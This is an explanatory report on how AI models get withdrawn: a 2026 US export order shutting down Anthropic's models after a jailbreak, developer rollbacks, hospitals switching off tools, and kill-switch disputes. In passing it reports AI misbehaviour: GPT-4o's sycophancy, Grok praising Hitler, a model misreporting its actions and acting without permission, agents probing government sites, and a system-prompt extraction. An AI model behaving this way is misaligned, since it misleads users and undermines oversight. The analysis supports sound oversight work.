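Anthropic's main objection was that no developer could meet the standard. It believes that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal, the same rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading company. An administration official partly addressed this objection, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A rule covering models that have both dangerous abilities and imperfect safeguards would be defensible, but developers learned of this one from an anonymous official after the shutdown.

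On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to state the standard. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked about the technical evaluations behind the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process in the statute it relied on.

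In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay two days earlier, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Favouritism was a real concern because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but the lack of published criteria made it hard for them to disprove it.

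Much of the outside criticism was also about process. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, called the approach "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems and lost access without warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts this with a US national security memorandum, issued a week earlier, requiring that no company be able to cut off the government's own AI.

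#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter requires no public rulemaking, so the department could act within a day. It is doubtful that this power covered the case, because the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

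Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed the order the evening it arrived, so even a successful lawsuit could not have prevented the shutdown.

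### One day to order, five hours to shut down, 18 days to restore

The letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. The interval is longer if one starts counting earlier, since Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak slightly before that conversation and the National Security Agency had wanted controls before Fable was a public product. It was short in any case, partly because the department skipped ordinary procedural steps, such as giving the company a written finding and time to answer it.

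Anthropic then took at most four hours and 40 minutes to switch the models off, finishing about nine hours after the 1 pm call. It could act this quickly because it controlled its own service and chose to obey an order it disagreed with. A developer that preferred to fight in court might have left its model running for days. The order also had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which could write the same exploit code but was not under Anthropic's control.

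Restoring access took far longer than cutting it off. The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US institutions after 14 days, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 was unavailable for between 18 and 19 days, almost a hundred times as long as the shutdown had taken. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those hosts to re-enable it. Talks had stalled within four days of the order, and it was still unclear when Mythos 5 was partially cleared what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The two sides had no agreed test for whether a model was safe, so they had to negotiate one while the models were offline.

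The order shows that a government can have a model withdrawn worldwide in an evening when the developer runs the service and complies. One case is not enough to tell how fast governments usually act, and nobody can say whether this order prevented an attack. On the published evidence, it looks more like a false withdrawal than a justified one, because the flaw Amazon demonstrated gave attackers little. That judgment relies heavily on Anthropic's own tests, and a government evaluation could overturn it by showing that the technique enabled more than those tests found.

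#### What Anthropic gave in return

The technical fix was a new classifier, trained with the government's help, that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

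The other terms went well beyond the flaw. Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited commitments by Anthropic to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement for Fable and Mythos if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The administration also made a request of OpenAI, which on 26 June limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

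## How fast do developers roll back their own models?

Developers have left faults of their own making in place for between 16 hours and more than four months. Most of the delay usually came from recognising the problem and deciding what to do about it, which a developer has to do itself when there is no government order. By comparison, Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of a government order in June 2026.

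### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed because it made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This account is the fuller of the company's two and the source of most of the dates below. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported which users got the old version back first.

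| Date | Event | Time since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say the new version feels slightly off | |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout | |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout | 1 day |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to go back, and changes the system prompt late that night | 3 days |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version | 4 days |
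| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version; paying users are still waiting | 5 days |

The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. The company had spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Users complained immediately, and on Sunday chief executive Sam Altman agreed that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported.

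As a stopgap, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old instructions, which told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. A company can change a few lines of text much faster than it can replace a model for 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. New instructions can dampen a habit learned in training but don't remove it from the weights.

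#### The warning that OpenAI overruled

OpenAI's checks before release included automated tests, trials by experienced staff and an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The automated test results were good and the A/B users liked the update, but some of the staff testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment.

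The A/B test was badly suited to detecting this fault. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so flattery can improve a model's results in a test of whether users like it. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each seemed beneficial on their own, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

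Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss the update's sycophancy. If the employees are right, part of the company had recognised the fault before the general release, and the delay came from getting the rest of the company to act on it.

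#### A rollback to another faulty version

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and Altman's remark about recent updates applied to it too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August. It therefore took more than four months from the March release, rather than five days, to deal with the fault.

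The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases show why which version developers restore can matter as much as how fast they restore it, although an earlier version might not have prevented them.

#### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures help to catch faults before release, but none sets a deadline for withdrawing a model found to be faulty afterwards.

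OpenAI appears to have kept the promise about launches at least once. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed on safety, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking the user's permission. This was an easier decision than a rollback because the public had not begun to depend on the model.

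### Other rollbacks

Some of the cases below are not strictly rollbacks. xAI suspended part of its service, Anthropic reversed or repaired changes to the software around its models, and Meta removed a feature.

| Case | Fault or feature introduced | Company acted | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
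| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code: overly short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |
| Meta AI: images based on Instagram accounts | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 3 days |

xAI's update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time and accidentally brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and another told it to follow the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began praising Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the replies on X at about 3 pm, going by its own figure of 16 hours. People could still chat with Grok privately, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. Musk later wrote that he had spent several hours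 trying to correct Grok's political leanings through the system prompt. He blamed his lack of success on "garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative.

Anthropic was much slower with Claude Code, its programming tool, even though the faults lay in settings and instructions that were easy to change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a different reason for each delay:

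- The company had deliberately reduced how long the model reasoned, to shorten waiting times. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the old default only after most users had left it unchanged.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.
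- An instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance on one of them, and Anthropic reversed the change immediately.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic has since promised broader tests and gradual rollouts, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers.

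Meta had no fault to diagnose because its feature, which let people generate images based on public Instagram accounts, worked as designed. Meta launched it on a Tuesday and dropped it that Friday after criticism from a Hollywood union and others, according to *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey). *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after only a day.

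Companies moved fastest when the fault was public and embarrassing. Anyone on X could see Grok's replies, and a single screenshot could prove the problem. Claude Code's users each saw a tool that was somewhat worse than they remembered. Many dangerous faults would be more like Claude Code's. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice in private conversations, the company has to compare many conversations before it can tell that anything has changed. A company that can reverse a change within hours may therefore take weeks to do it, and makers of medical devices have similar delays.

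Averaging these intervals would not give a typical speed, because the public record is incomplete. It omits faults that companies never noticed or left alone, as well as quiet rollbacks made within the hour. Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's own accounts described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, and the Times could explain why the company had settled for it only after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees.

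### When users want the old model back

Rolling back the April update was easy to defend because the most vocal users hated it. But users objected in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. They complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

GPT-5 was safer than the model it replaced. It pushed back more against delusional thinking, and a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI was replacing an ageing model rather than recalling a dangerous one, but an emergency withdrawal would have upset the same people. The company later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

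Losing a model can distress users, but their protests are a poor guide to whether withdrawing it was a mistake. The people who object most strongly to losing a sycophantic model may include those it is harming. Advance notice would reduce the distress. According to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI gave programmers about three months' notice before it was due to end their access to one version of GPT-4o in February 2026. But a developer cannot give that much notice if the model is dangerous.

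Companies also have a commercial reason to listen to such protests. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

### Who inside the company decides?

OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o episode do not identify who approved the update or who ordered the rollback. The Times reported that Turley was overseeing the update, so the executive responsible for ChatGPT's growth was in charge of a change that increased its use. The testers who objected evidently could not stop the release.

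The leading developers publish safety frameworks with more detail about who decides. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, was more explicit about models already in use. If a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some answers. If no temporary measure was good enough, the company would replace the model with a less capable one. Anthropic promised to act promptly, but neither company's framework set a limit in hours or days. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

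The triggers in both documents were capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping to make biological weapons, so a flattering chatbot would not have met them. OpenAI had narrowed its framework about a week before the GPT-4o update and left the risk of manipulation largely to its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was a mistake to give deception lower priority. Another researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change was reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to test for before release. Because of that difficulty, the first clear evidence may come from the public, which makes a rule for withdrawing models after release more necessary.

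OpenAI has since tightened its controls, mainly on models still in development. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before staff can use it. In September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company left the decision to resume to its own judgment, saying it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government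 sites*).

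## Can an organisation that uses an AI model stop it by itself?

A deployer can usually stop using an AI model at its own site without anyone's permission. A hospital that distrusts a tool can disconnect it from patient records, or leave it running and hide its output from staff. It can keep its current version by refusing an update, or go back to an older one if the supplier still supports it. It can also buy from another supplier. The hospital doesn't have to wait for the developer to recognise a fault, which was often the slowest part of the rollbacks at OpenAI and Anthropic.

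To stop an AI model by itself, an organisation has to notice the fault without being told, have somebody with the authority to act, and manage without the tool. These conditions matter to more hospitals every year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, typically for about nine purposes each.

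### How Michigan switched off a sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The case is old, and the model predicted risks rather than generating text, but few later cases of a hospital stopping an AI tool are as well documented.

The model came from Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic patient records. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Michigan set its alert threshold for inpatients at 6.

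COVID-19 then changed the hospital's mix of patients. The virus now often caused fevers that would earlier have suggested a bacterial infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the case as an extreme example of dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because its current patients differ from those in its training data.

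Nurses reported that they were getting more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by the researcher Karandeep Singh, decided to stop using the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

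Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%). Three weeks after the first cases, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634 (21%). Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by about a third.

These figures support the nurses' complaint, but the researchers did not test whether the model had become less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The committee had a good reason to act either way, because the nurses could not respond to so many alerts. It also gave up little proven benefit, since researchers had not shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

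### What gets in the way

Michigan was well placed to question the model because it had researchers who could test it. They examined nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could get credit for cases that staff had already spotted. Michigan's team did not count warnings that came after staff had acted. On a standard measure, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect, the model scored 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

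According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic objected that Michigan's low alert threshold would produce more false alarms. The threshold may explain some of the false alarms, but not the 63%, because that measure compares patients' scores without using a threshold.

Hospitals without such researchers have to rely more on the vendor's figures, which may not hold for their own patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals used Epic's tool and that its performance varied between them. Some vendors have no better evidence, or don't share it. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) heard about both problems from hospital staff when they interviewed 89 people, most of them from health organisations, for *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*.

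Turning off a tool also disrupts the work that staff have organised around it. If a hospital turns off a program that writes up every consultation, doctors must go back to writing their own notes the same day. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to plan how staff will work without a tool before it goes live, so that taking it offline does not interrupt care.

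Switching suppliers takes longer, especially if the tool is part of the patient record system. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals using AI to write messages to patients got it only from their record supplier. To replace such a tool, a hospital needs an outside product that works with its records, and the record supplier may have little interest in helping a competitor. Image-reading programs are probably easier to replace, since 73% of the hospitals using them got them only from sources other than their record supplier.

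Contracts can also take away options. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of healthcare organisations and their suppliers, warns of one-sided terms that shift risk to hospitals and of AI components hidden among a vendor's subcontractors. The council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) offers sample contract language on updates and recommends advance notice of changes and a procedure for rolling a model back. Without such terms, a hospital may be unable to stay on a particular version of a model that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can replace it at any time.

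Large customers can push for better terms. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe, a program that listens to consultations and writes the notes. When the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data, CommonSpirit dropped the vendor, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A 25-member committee made the decision and has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. A rural hospital with 25 beds could make the same decision, but the vendor would have less reason to offer concessions to keep its business.

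### Who checks the models, and who can stop them?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it, but nobody knows how many have a body with the authority to stop it. ONC, the federal health technology office, analysed a 2024 survey of hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. In 18%, the respondent did not know, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. Two-thirds had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating predictive AI, but the survey had no question about whether it could switch a model off.

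Fewer hospitals seem to check AI tools on their own patients. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen) cites research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to look for bias. In a 2026 survey of 25 health-system executives, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% said that their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but the methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that some hospitals have adopted generative AI without complete safeguards.

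For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people, mostly staff in American and British radiology departments. Some hospitals' AI committees could block a tool, while others only gave advice. One committee member worried that if the committee refused too often, colleagues would find ways around it. Interviewees also disagreed about who should monitor a tool in use. One American radiologist said their hospital trusted vendors to report on their own products because it lacked the resources to check.

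Frontline staff sometimes turn off an AI tool without a committee's decision. A British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that practitioners had turned off a stroke-detection system that had been introduced without proper consultation. Staff can act quickly this way, but the hospital may never find out whether the tool was faulty or merely unpopular.

Many of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and early 2023 had never updated or decommissioned a model. They said the decision was very hard when nobody clearly owned the model, but that a serious safety problem called for urgent action. Joyce and colleagues found in 2026 that hospitals still often lacked clear accountability for individual tools. They recommend naming the person who makes the final safety decision and agreeing in advance which results would trigger a pause. Michigan's committee could act within weeks because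 it already existed when the nurses complained.

### Guidance that some hospitals cannot afford to follow

In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes companies. It asks each hospital to:

- set up an AI committee with clinical, technical and legal expertise;
- test tools on local patients before using them;
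- keep checking for errors, bias and declining performance, most often where a tool is closest to patient care;
- obtain validation and bias data from vendors;
- report safety events confidentially to an independent body.

The committee is supposed to oversee a tool throughout its life, but the summary by Palmieri and colleagues includes no requirement about who can switch it off in an emergency.

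Their main criticism is about cost. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are in rural areas with little money. Such a hospital tends to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances, because it may not be able to afford an independent bias audit. Palmieri and colleagues also question why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. Hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent agency exists for AI.

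As of December 2025, the guidance was not an accreditation requirement, but it could still affect lawsuits. Courts may consult it when deciding what counts as reasonable care, and a doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A hospital that could not afford the checks might then be liable for failing to do them, although courts may take its resources into account.

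The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test tools for hospitals. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that an industry-heavy coalition would entrench the dominant vendors. Central testing would spare small hospitals much of the initial evaluation, but hospitals would still need to monitor the tools themselves, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, as Epic's did.

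### When only the vendor and the hospital are left

The FDA can order or request a recall of AI software only if the software counts as a medical device. Some programs that support clinical decisions do, but many documentation and administrative tools are outside the FDA's authority, and some aren't covered by any federal regulation, according to Joyce and colleagues. Automated note-taking was hospitals' most common use of AI in 2025, with 73% using it, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists it as not regulated by the FDA.

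Suppose an update causes a hospital's note-taking program to leave out patients' allergies. The hospital can switch the program off and complain to the vendor. The vendor then decides whether to fix the fault, withdraw the program elsewhere or warn its other customers. The main pressure on the vendor comes from its contracts, the risk of being sued and any state law on healthcare AI.

Kim and colleagues argue that vendors have an interest in presenting their products as exempt from regulation, because hospitals then pay for checks that the vendors would otherwise have to carry out.

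### Tessa: a vendor's upgrade and a charity's surprise

A similar gap between vendor and deployer appeared outside hospitals in 2023. Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Its designers gave it only prewritten answers because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. The company Cass ran it for free. In 2022 Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

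In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association's (NEDA) chatbot. It told her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the association screenshots.

The warnings had begun about seven months earlier, in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. That wording was soon gone, but Tessa stayed online. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA had reported another bad answer, from the generative feature, in early 2023. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know what he was referring to.

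NEDA first suspected outsiders. Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600% as "bad actors" tried to trick the chatbot, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had gone wrong, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). That would be about 25 messages. She later blamed Cass. She said it had never told NEDA about the change, which NEDA would not have approved. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both could be right, because a contract can allow upgrades in general terms without the charity realising that one will remove the chatbot's main safeguard. Manufacturers and hospitals have similarly blamed each other for infections from duodenoscopes, flexible scopes for examining the gut.

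NEDA also had little to put in Tessa's place. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after the news that it planned to replace its helpline staff with the chatbot. Thompson denied that Tessa was ever meant as a replacement. Either way, NEDA was closing a helpline that had run for more than 20 years, and people looking for help were left with a screening tool, a map of resources and other online material.

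### Who else finds out?

A deployer that stops using a model protects only the people it serves. If Cass had given other customers the same feature, NEDA's decision did not protect their users. The sepsis model produced more alerts at many hospitals in spring 2020, but the medical journal letter describing Michigan's decision appeared only in July 2021, 15 months later. Some hospitals may have heard sooner through colleagues, but that is an unreliable way to spread a safety warning.

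Many faults never reach even the hospital's own safety team. Patients often report medical errors, but they rarely know that AI played a part in their care, and staff may blame something else. Joyce and colleagues explain that Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone uses the flag, a clinician from the AI team investigates with the people responsible for the tool.

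Sharing such findings between hospitals is harder. Staff told Ganesh and colleagues that worries about liability and reputation discouraged it. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI faults. They also describe a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools and can reveal a problem across many hospitals before any one of them has enough cases to see it.

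These channels are voluntary in the United States, but Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to report dangerous high-risk systems as well as suspend them. A report is most useful if it reaches the vendor or a regulator with power over the product, because a hospital that hears the warning can switch off only its own copy.

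## Should a customer be able to stop the developer switching a model off?

A developer that can remove a dangerous model within hours can also cut off a customer who depends on it. A military planner halfway through an evacuation would lose the model just as suddenly whether the developer had found a serious flaw, objected to the operation or wanted to retire an old version. Customers with enough bargaining power therefore ask for a guarantee that the developer cannot switch the model off. If they get that guarantee and the model turns out to be faulty, the customer has to stop it.

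### The US rule against kill switches

The US government now demands a guarantee that companies can't switch off the AI it uses for military and intelligence work. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers any AI system that US personnel "depend on for their missions". Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

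The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so a vendor that kept a remote off switch would not comply even if it promised never to use it. It is less clear whether officials could agree to such a switch. In the memorandum, the words about approval directly follow "materially modify" and may apply only to modification, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well.

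Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contract termination as the backstop to the ban on kill switches. This backstop is awkward because an agency that ends the contract may lose the model it wanted to keep. The memorandum also tells agencies to speed up buying from several vendors, which would make that loss easier to bear.

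The government becomes mainly responsible for stopping a faulty model. The memorandum requires testing and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Its public text sets no deadline for that action and gives no instructions to a developer that finds a fault in a model it can no longer reach.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

NSPM-11 came three months after the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute that began over limits on use. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District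 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to the military, even though the first implied that it was a danger.

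Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this ban. The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

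The Pentagon's case rested partly on a fear that Anthropic might cut off its access to Claude. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Under Secretary Emil Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

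### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The evidence before the California court supported Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch. Anthropic's only part in deploying a model is to hand it to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

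The government did not rebut this evidence, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later his second declaration left out that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the final arguments, the government's stated concern was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law behind this designation concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on a contract term. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military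 faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His point has force even if the vendor has no kill switch, because a customer that expects a dispute over every new use cannot plan around the product.

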